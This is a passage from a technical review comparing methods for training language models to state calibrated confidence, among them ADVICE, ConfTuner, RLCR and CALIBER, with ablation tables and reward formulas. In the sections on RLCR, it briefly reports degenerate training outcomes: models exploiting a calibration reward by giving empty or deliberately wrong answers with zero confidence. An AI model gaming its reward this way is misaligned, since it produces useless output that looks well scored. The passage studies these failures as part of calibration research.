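| Llama | Self-consistency | 1.5 | 0.071 | 74.0% |
| Llama | ConfTuner | 9.5 | 0.095 | 58.4% |
| Llama | ADVICE | 7.9 | 0.066 | 73.4% |

The untrained Gemma's Brier score suggests an accuracy of about 95%. After training, its net calibration error was 14.2 points, the same as its ECE, so at that accuracy its confidence must have been too low at every level and would have averaged about 80%. Llama also became underconfident, by 7.7 points.

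One would expect this from training on pairs in which exactly half the answers are right. Whether it matters depends on how the stated confidence is used. Someone who wants to check the 50 most doubtful answers out of 1,000 would do far better with the trained Gemma, because the untrained model's ranking is close to random. Someone who reads "80%" as a probability would get a worse estimate from the trained model than from the untrained one. A developer with some labelled science questions could correct the overall level of confidence after training without changing the ranking.

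Self-consistency, which needs no training, is the stronger alternative to ADVICE here. The model answers the question five times and states its confidence each time. The final score is the total confidence stated for one answer, the one given with the highest confidence in any single run, divided by the total confidence across all five runs. On SciQ, this gave about the same AUROC as ADVICE and a much lower ECE, though it requires five answers instead of one. On TriviaQA, MMLU and LogiQA, ADVICE had the lower ECE and the higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Self-consistency still raised AUROC over the default in seven of them, for example from 51.6% to 68.5% for Mistral on TriviaQA, and it lowered ECE somewhat for Llama and Mistral on all three datasets. Its results were worst for Gemma, whose ECE on TriviaQA rose from 21.9 to 28.5 and whose AUROC on LogiQA was 44.8%,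 worse than chance.

### Do the trained models use their answers?

Seo and colleagues claim that the gains are "causally driven by stronger answer dependence". To support this, they examined the trained models in three ways.

The researchers again replaced the answer with padding tokens, for Llama on TriviaQA and Mistral on LogiQA. Before ADVICE training, both models stayed highly confident without an answer. After training, they shifted much of their probability to the lowest ratings, such as E, 0 or 1. This is good evidence that the answer now affects their confidence. It doesn't show that the models can tell one real answer from another, such as Nevada from California, because a model could learn to distrust anything that doesn't look like its usual answers, including padding. The larger Gemma 3 27B, which had no such training, also dropped to its lowest rating when researchers corrupted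 its answer.

Attention Rollout estimates how much one part of the text draws on another. After training, its score for how much the confidence draws on the answer was significantly higher. But ADVICE adjusts only the attention components of the network, so almost any effect it has on confidence must come through changes in attention. A more informative comparison would apply the same measure to ConfTuner, or to a model trained simply to state lower numbers.

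Integrated Gradients, which estimates each token's influence on the output, gave a more detailed picture of a single example. The answer was "Exile", and its rank among the most influential tokens in Gemma changed as training went on:

| Training step | Rank of "Exile" |
|---|---|
| 0 | not in the top ten |
| 100 | not in the top ten |
| 200 | 8th |
| 300 | 2nd |
| 400 | 1st |
| 500 | 3rd |

The answer clearly gained influence, but at step 300 the words "Kiss" and "You", which appear to come from the question, were also in the top ten. Training may have increased the influence of content of all kinds and reduced that of formatting. The ranking also leaves out the sign of the influence, so it doesn't show whether "Exile" raised or lowered the confidence. Seo and colleagues say only that Llama's scores were "reallocated" during training.

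The ADVICE paper doesn't report how much the trained models' stated confidence changes when one answer is swapped for another, although its case for answer-independence began with that measurement. It would show directly how much more the confidence depends on the answer than before training, and whether it is higher for the right one.

All three tests show that training changed how the models treat their answers, and the main results show that calibration improved, but neither establishes that the first change caused the second. A large fall in ECE does not prove that a model has started to use its answer. Zhao and colleagues overwrote the outputs of ten components in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with fixed averages, and ECE on PopQA fell from 0.570 to 0.018. These averages were the same for every question and answer, so they could not have given the model any information about the particular answer.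 The effect did not carry over to MMLU, where ECE barely moved (from 0.171 to 0.166).

### Which loss removes the overconfidence?

The ablation, in which Seo and colleagues trained models with some of the losses left out, is more informative about the cause. All versions kept the language-modelling loss, which trains the model to write the right answer. The table shows the results on TriviaQA, with ECE and the size of the net calibration error in percentage points:

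| Losses on confidence | Gemma: ECE | Net error | Brier | Llama: ECE | Net error | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 23.0 | 0.256 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0.173 |
| Divergence | 8.6 | 1.1 | 0.167 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 0.142 |
| Margin | 16.8 | 0.9 | 0.202 | 17.4 | 6.8 | 0.206 |
| Sum | 21.1 | 21.1 | 0.242 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 0.268 |
| Divergence and margin | 11.0 | 4.0 | 0.173 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 0.168 |
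| Divergence and sum | 15.3 | 14.8 | 0.189 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 0.178 |
| Margin and sum | 20.9 | 20.2 | 0.237 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 0.253 |
| All (ADVICE) | 6.2 | 5.1 | 0.163 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 0.148 |

The divergence loss worked well by itself, although it does not specify which answer should get the higher confidence. It cut Gemma's ECE from 23.0 to 8.6 points and its net error almost to zero. For Llama, it gave a better ECE and Brier score on TriviaQA than the full method did.

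The paper reports no AUROC for the ablation, so one cannot read off whether the confidences came apart in the right direction. The Brier score is enough to work it out. Let D be the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones, a the accuracy and g the net calibration error. Then

Brier ≥ a(1 − a)(1 − D)² + g²

Gemma's accuracy was about 71%, so a(1 − a) is about 0.206. With a Brier score of 0.167 and a net error of 0.011, D must be at least 0.10, so right answers received on average at least ten percentage points more confidence than wrong ones.

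This is probably the paper's best evidence for answer-independence, although Seo and colleagues don't use it that way. If a model is trained only to make its confidence differ between two answers, and it then gives higher confidence to the right one, it must already have had some information about which was right. It only needed training to use that information in its stated confidence. The fall in overconfidence also makes sense, since a model near the top of the scale can separate two answers only by lowering its confidence in one of them.

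Two things weaken this reading. The model may only have learned to give high confidence to its preferred answer, which was correct in every training pair and is usually correct on TriviaQA. The effect was also weaker on other questions. With the divergence loss alone, the net error on MMLU was 11.7 points for Gemma and 20.1 for Llama, compared with 22.5 and 27.7 without any loss on confidence. Adding the sum loss reduced it to 7.1 and 2.0.

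The sum loss shows that overconfidence can also disappear for a reason unrelated to the answer, since a model can satisfy this loss by stating 50% every time. With this loss alone, Llama's net error on TriviaQA was 32.5 points. Llama gets 75% to 78% of these questions right, so overconfidence of that size would put its average confidence above 100%. It must instead have stated about 45% on average. Its Brier score of 0.268 is close to the 0.28 it would get by stating 45% every time. The sum loss turned an overconfident model into a badly underconfident one, apparently with little regard to the answer. Gemma's net error of 21.1 points fits an average confidence of either 92% or 50%, so we can't tell whether the loss had no effect on Gemma or made it underconfident too.

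The margin loss did less well. By itself, it left Gemma with an ECE of 16.8 points but a net error of only 0.9, so confidence was much too high for some answers and much too low for others, as one would expect from a loss that a model can best satisfy by stating 100% or 0%. In Seo and colleagues' table, adding the margin loss to the divergence loss made ECE and the Brier score worse for both models, on TriviaQA and on MMLU, although they conclude that the two losses work better together than either does alone. The margin loss did help on TriviaQA when the sum loss was also present, lowering ECE from 15.3 to 6.2 for Gemma and from 19.5 to 10.4 for Llama.

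The ablation suggests that overconfidence can be reduced either by making confidence depend on the answer or by just lowering it. ADVICE does both, so its headline figures don't show how much each contributes.

### A control that would settle it

The rise in AUROC looks like better evidence for answer-dependence than the fall in ECE, since lowering every stated confidence by the same amount could reduce ECE but would not improve the ranking. But the tests contain only one answer per question, so better estimates of question difficulty would also raise AUROC. Training on pairs doesn't directly reward such estimates, though the model could still learn to make them.

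The nearest thing to a control comes from Li and colleagues, who asked their ConfTuner version of Llama to state its confidence before its answer. The table shows AUROC in percent:

| Questions | Untrained, before answering | ConfTuner, before answering | Untrained, after answering | ConfTuner, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58.2 | 65.7 | 60.2 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K | 54.5 | 62.4 | 50.3 | 70.1 |
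| Average of five sets | 59.5 | 64.3 | 59.2 | 67.4 |

On average, the untrained model ranked its answers no better after writing them than before, as answer-independence predicts. Training added 8.2 points of AUROC when the model stated its confidence after the answer and 4.8 points when it stated its confidence first, so more than half of the gain was available from the question alone. On TriviaQA, the question alone accounted for nearly all of the gain (7.5 of 8.0 points), but on GSM8K's mathematics problems, where the response gives the model more to check, it accounted for less than half. Li and colleagues correctly conclude from the remaining difference that the answer is informative about confidence. However, ConfTuner was trained only to state its confidence after the answer, and training it to state its confidence first might have closed more of the gap.

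The decisive experiment for ADVICE would be to train a second copy of each model on the same topic and for the same number of steps, but with the answer hidden whenever the model states its confidence. Researchers could block attention to the answer from every later token, or ask for the confidence before the answer. The copy would learn to predict the model's success rate on each question, a target that Finlay and colleagues already use for confidence stated before answering. The training questions would have to include ones the model usually gets wrong, because a model trained only on questions it can answer learns little about difficulty. Any advantage ADVICE had over this copy in ECE or AUROC would be the part of its gain that depends on the answer. Existing results suggest that the difference would be small in ECE and larger in AUROC.

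Without any new training, one could sample several answers to each test question, have the ADVICE model rate them, and calculate AUROC only between right and wrong answers to the same question. A model whose confidence doesn't depend on its answer must score exactly 50%, however closely its confidence tracks the difficulty of the question. One that merely gives its most likely answer the highest rating would score badly on questions where that answer is wrong.

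### Small models, short answers and no replication yet

All ADVICE results come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2024, that answered with a few keywords or an option letter. Seo and colleagues suggest trying long texts and complex reasoning next. A long answer would change the problem considerably, because it can be partly right and its reasoning gives the model something to check even without special training. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

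No independent group seems to have retrained ADVICE. Zhao and colleagues cite its diagnosis, but they study models that were not trained with it. The only figures that two groups have both measured are for ConfTuner, a rival method. On TriviaQA, the ConfTuner version of Llama had an ECE of 3.9 points and an AUROC of 68.2% in Li and colleagues' tests, and 5.2 points and 66.3% in Seo and colleagues' tests.

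## Do other ways of training confidence on the answer work as well?

ADVICE trains a model to state different confidences in two answers. A simpler approach scores each stated confidence against whether the answer was right, without specifying what the confidence should be based on. Li and colleagues' ConfTuner does this, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as ADVICE when both were trained on the same questions. Reinforcement learning can do the same for reasoning models. The best controlled comparison suggests that stating confidence after the answer matters more than training it on that particular answer's correctness.

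### A score without pairs

ConfTuner has the model answer a question and then looks at the probability qᵢ that it gives to each possible confidence score i, from 0 to N (where N is 9 or 100). If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

L = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

This is the model's average Brier score if it samples its confidence from those probabilities. It equals (y − μ)² plus the variance of the confidence, where μ is the average confidence. A model that is equally likely to write 90% and 50% therefore has a loss 0.04 higher than one that always writes 70%, so training also favours settling on a single confidence.

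Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the score closest to its true chance of being right. Their proof conditions that chance only on the question, which would make it the model's average success rate on that question. But the model states its confidence after answering, so its confidence can also depend on the answer, and the same proof works for P(correct | question, answer).

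The loss therefore rewards a model for using its answer whenever the answer carries information. In the invented example about Mike Tyson's boxing license, using the answer cut the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.09. But in practice the reward is indirect, because ConfTuner trains on only one answer per question.

Training took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and about four minutes on four GPUs. Averaged over five question sets, the results were:

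| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Discrimination improved by a similar amount for Llama and Qwen, but Qwen stayed badly calibrated. Its ECE was 0.42 even on new HotpotQA questions, the kind it was trained on.

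In another experiment, they left Llama's network unchanged and trained only a linear layer that reads the activations at the last token of the response. With well-chosen initial weights, this layer raised the average AUROC to 0.656, achieving about three quarters of ConfTuner's improvement. So most of the information that ConfTuner teaches the model to state was already in the activations once the model had answered. But the layer could still have been detecting the difficulty of the question, since those activations reflect the question too.

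### A reward for every sampled answer

Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and nothing discourages a model from sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty for the stated confidence c:

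reward = y − (c − y)²

The method is called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes 32 responses to each question, each with its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Many questions get both right and wrong answers, so RLCR directly rewards the model for telling them apart, without anyone constructing pairs.

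If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p² − (c − p)²

The second term is best when the confidence equals p, and the first is best when the model gives the answer most likely to be right. Answering Nevada with a calibrated confidence of 90% earns 0.81 on average, while answering California with a calibrated confidence of 10% earns 0.01. RLCR therefore encourages the model to answer Nevada more often as well as to state low confidence in California. But as the model stops answering California, it has fewer differences between answers to learn from.

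The accuracy reward is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. The logarithmic score can have the same effect even with the accuracy reward. A model that states 50% confidence and is right half the time would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a toy task of predicting the next of a few random draws, a model trained this way gave such wrong answers on nearly every question. A model trained this way on HotpotQA didn't, and its results were only slightly worse than with the Brier penalty.

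The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, from some of which the researchers had removed passages needed for the answer. The table gives results on HotpotQA and the average over six other question sets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
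| RLVR and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, then the Brier penalty on confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR did about as well as a separate classifier on HotpotQA and clearly better elsewhere, and it lost almost no accuracy. It also lowered ECE with OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, but the AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.58 for both.

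The third row gives a reason not to rely on the incentive alone. Damani and colleagues took a model that had finished RLVR and applied the Brier penalty only to the analysis and the confidence, leaving the answers as they were. The model stated its confidence after the answer and the score was proper, yet its AUROC was barely above chance. Its Brier score was 0.24, the same as if it had always stated its average accuracy. They suggest that RLVR may have left the model with too little variety in its output to learn from. A proper score rewards answer-grounded confidence most, but a model may still learn to state only its average accuracy.

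The researchers compared how much RLCR's confidence varied over 16 fresh analyses of one finished solution and over 16 complete solutions to the same question. It varied noticeably more between solutions, so it must respond to something in the solution. That could be the reasoning as much as the answer, and some of the 16 solutions may have reached the same answer. The researchers call the distribution over complete solutions "answer-independent", meaning only that they did not hold the answer fixed.

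A coherence check gave a similar result. The researchers sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 100%, as they should. On other questions the totals often exceeded 100%, but by less than after RLVR.

### Moving wrong answers out of the top range

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions with what is algebraically the same reward: 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. They looked closely at what happened to the wrong answers:

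| Confidence in wrong answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Above 50%, up to 70% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| Above 30%, up to 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Above 10%, up to 30% | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| 10% or lower | 4.7% | 33.2% |

Average confidence fell from 87% to 40% after training, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The paper reports that ECE fell from 38.3 points to 4.9, but the first figure must be too low, because average confidence before training was 52 points above accuracy. The figures for confidence above 50% also conflict, since in a separate summary only 3.5% of wrong answers had confidence that high after training, but confident errors became rare either way.

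The training did more than lower the model's usual confidence. The Brier score after training was 0.166, compared with the 0.23 the model would have got by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. But the added information seems to be mainly about the question, not the particular answer. Guo and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that the correlation between confidence and the question's success rate rose from 0.18 to 0.52, while the typical spread of confidence across answers to the same question fell from 12.1 to 6.2 points.

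If training had mainly taught the model to distinguish Nevada from California, we might expect its confidence to vary more across answers to the same question, but it varied less. There could be good reasons for that, for instance if much of the earlier variation was noise or if the trained model gave more consistent answers. The remaining variation could also follow correctness more closely, but we can't tell without an AUROC for answers to the same question. Evidently, though, a model can lose most of its confident errors while its confidence becomes more alike across its answers to each question.

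The trained confidence was useful for deciding when to look something up. When Guo and colleagues used it to trigger a document search, the model searched on 48% of questions and got 41.6% exactly right. The untrained model got 21.8% when its own stated confidence was used the same way, and an untrained model that always searched got 28.4%. Some of that gain comes from the trained model's better answers.

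### One report before reasoning and one after

RLCR trains a single report on a single target. In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues, at Cohere Labs, have the model state its confidence twice, before it starts reasoning and after it has answered. They train the first report on the share of the 32 sampled responses that are right, s, and the second on whether this particular answer is right, y:

reward = y + f + [1 − (c_before − s)²] + [1 − (c_after − y)²]

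Here f is 1 if the response has the required format, and otherwise the response earns nothing. If the model gave the correct answer, Nevada, in 24 of 32 responses, the target for the first report would be 75% in every response. The target for the second report would be 100% when the answer was Nevada and 0% when it was California.

Training all the parts together from the start did not work. This kind of reinforcement learning compares the 32 responses with one another, and they all share the target s. If the model begins every response with "80%", all the first reports earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The other rewards vary much more, so they obscure any differences in the reward for the first report. Finlay and colleagues found that the first reports collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They therefore began with a warm-up that trained only the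 first report and the format. It lasted 400 of the 500 training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of 500 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

They then compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods (hence "lite"), using the same starting models, mathematics problems and reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table shows the results on new problems of the same kind. CALIBER's results are for the confidence it states after the answer.

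| Method | Confidence stated | Target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | after | none | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| CoCA-lite | before | success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| COREA-lite | after | success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| RLCR | after | this answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| DCPO-lite | after | halfway between | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
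| CALIBER | both | one for each report | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE at both sizes, and its accuracy was within two points of RLVR's. These in-domain figures make every method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers used the same problems to choose each method's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

DCPO-lite uses the same kind of halfway target as Wang and colleagues, and the resulting bias can be large. If a model assigns a 90% probability to Nevada being right and 10% to California, and its success rate is 70%, its best reports under this target are 80% for Nevada and 40% for California, which are in the right order but only half as far apart as they should be.

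### Position matters more than the target

CoCA-lite at 30B is the clearest case of good calibration without discrimination. Its ECE of 0.023 is nearly the best in the table, but its AUROC is at about chance level. Its Brier score of 0.143 is almost exactly what it would get by stating its overall accuracy, 82.8%, as its confidence in every answer.

COREA-lite has the same target, but the model states its confidence after the answer instead of before the reasoning. This change raised AUROC from 0.681 to 0.793 at 7B and from 0.508 to 0.787 at 30B. It also raised AUROC on all three sets of other questions (GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA) at both sizes. RLCR differs from COREA-lite in using the answer's own correctness as the target instead of the success rate, which had a much smaller and less consistent effect. COREA-lite had the higher AUROC in seven of eight comparisons, though one of its largest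 leads was on GPQA at 30B, where RLCR's accuracy had dropped to 43%, compared with 59% for COREA-lite.

This result seems at first to count against answer-specific targets. Wang and colleagues point out that using the success rate alone gives every answer to a question the same target, which removes the distinction between them. Why, then, does a model trained this way separate right answers from wrong ones so well?

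One reason is that most of the AUROC comes from comparing answers to different questions, where knowing how hard each question is helps a lot. The success rate is also a much less noisy target than a single answer's label. For a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.46 for a single label but only 0.08 for the average over 32 answers.

The other reason is that a model may still learn to use its answer. Suppose that two kinds of question look alike and are equally common, and that the model gets 90% of one kind right and 30% of the other. If it can tell whether its answer is right, a right answer suggests that the question was of the easy kind. The best estimate of the success rate is then 75% after a right answer and 37.5% after a wrong one. The answer is evidence about the target, even though the target is the same whichever answer the model gives.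 This works only as long as the model is unsure how hard the question is. If it knew the success rate exactly, it would have no reason to state different confidences in Nevada and California.

COREA-lite therefore shows that a model can discriminate well between correct and incorrect answers without answer-specific targets. The model may still use its answer when it states its confidence. The paper doesn't report AUROC among answers to the same question, where answer-specific targets should help most.

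### Swapping the targets

Finlay and colleagues also trained a version of CALIBER with the targets reversed, so that the report before reasoning learned from the individual answer's correctness and the report after it from the success rate. The table compares the reports after the answer:

| Model | Questions | ECE, matched | ECE, swapped | AUROC, matched | AUROC, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
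| 7B | Mathematics (in domain) | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.806 | 0.790 |
| 7B | GPQA | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.585 | 0.600 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.809 | 0.800 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| 30B | Mathematics (in domain) | 0.022 | 0.087 | 0.797 | 0.739 |
| 30B | GPQA | 0.025 | 0.143 | 0.731 | 0.725 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 0.111 | 0.256 | 0.857 | 0.840 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 0.399 | 0.536 | 0.673 | 0.698 |

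Swapping the targets raised ECE on every set outside the training domain, often by a lot, but hardly changed AUROC there (the average difference was less than half a point). One would have expected the reverse, since answer-specific targets are mainly meant to separate right answers from wrong ones. Here the answer-specific target seems to have helped the model lower its confidence on unfamiliar questions, which matters most on SimpleQA, where both models got only about 5% right.

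However, the swap changed the warm-up as well as the target, so it doesn't isolate the target's effect. The swapped models warmed up with COREA-lite's full objective, which also rewards right answers, whereas CALIBER's warm-up trained only the first report. The paper describes a 400-step warm-up for the swapped version without distinguishing between model sizes, so the 30B comparison may also differ in schedule.

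Comparing CALIBER with RLCR also casts doubt on what the answer-specific target contributes. Both train the report after the answer in the same way, but CALIBER had a lower ECE on all four sets at both model sizes, including 0.082 against 0.161 on TriviaQA at 7B. The improvement must come from the first report, the warm-up or both. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the model takes the prompt's difficulty into account because it first estimates its chances of answering correctly.

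At 7B this is plausible. At 30B the first report was not much of an estimate. One can work out from the paper's averages that it was about 93% on the mathematics problems, 11 points above accuracy, and on SimpleQA it was still 88%. The second report did most of the work, as the gap between average confidence in right and wrong answers shows:

| Questions | 7B, before | 7B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
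|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15.9 points | 29.0 points | 2.4 points | 22.2 points |
| GPQA | 1.8 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| TriviaQA | 12.7 | 27.3 | 1.4 | 27.2 |
| SimpleQA | 5.7 | 12.9 | 0.2 | 9.1 |

The gap widened in all eight cases, so the models' confidence clearly drew on what they had written. For example, the 7B model was asked how many people each person with flu infected per round if 196 people had it after two rounds. Its confidence started at 80%. It then set up an equation that had no whole-number solution, guessed 14 anyway and ended at 30%. The failed equation was reason enough for lower confidence, without any check of the number 14 itself. A model that gives short answers without reasoning, as in ADVICE, has no such working to use.

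### Learning doubt requires examples of doubt

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tests a question-level target without reinforcement learning or long reasoning. Cacioli, who also ran the confidence saturation study, had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. The number of right answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by that confidence.

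The preregistered version kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model mistakes. Almost all the remaining targets were near 95%, and the model learned to output 95% as its confidence. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 points. The plan was to stop at that point.

In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli put the other 893 questions back. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with the same targets shuffled between questions stayed at 0.501. The model now used almost only two scores, 95% and 5%, about equally often. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time when its score was 95% and 22.3% when it was 5%. Average confidence almost equalled accuracy, but the ECE works out at about 18 points, because the model was overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 5%. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training,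 so the discrimination may be partly due to changed answers.

ADVICE also drops the questions that a model gets wrong, but it avoids this failure because its training data includes a wrong answer with a low confidence target for each remaining question. The training data needs examples of low confidence, which can come from either hard questions or wrong answers.

The study provides little evidence about whether Gemma used its answer, because Gemma was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times on 85% of the questions. On those questions, the success rate equals the correctness of each answer. An answer-specific target could have added information only on the remaining 15%, and it may also add little for other models that rarely change their answers.

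### Newer schemes and larger models

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that after training with RLCR or DCPO, which reward sampled text, models' stated confidence still clustered at a few values, which right and wrong answers shared. A reward only rates the number that was sampled, whereas a differentiable loss gives the direction in which to change it. The paper's method, CREDO, therefore trains a differentiable readout of confidence instead of the written number. It also gives more weight to responses whose outcome contradicts the model's confidence. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on mathematics and code. ConfTuner keeps the written number but gets a similar benefit by using the probabilities of all the possible scores.

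The bunching varies between experiments. Damani and colleagues show RLCR using the full range of confidence values on HotpotQA, while Guo and colleagues' Llama model used only seven values. *RL-ARC* (2026) still uses written confidence and a Brier score, but takes the confidence from both the reasoning and the final answer. That could help distinguish what a model learns from its reasoning from what it learns from its answer.

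The largest model in these comparisons is the 30B model of Finlay and colleagues. Turtel and colleagues' 120B model was larger, but it forecast news events instead of judging its own answers. As a workaround for closed models, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. The much smaller model thus judged the answers slightly better than GPT-4o did, although neither judged them well.
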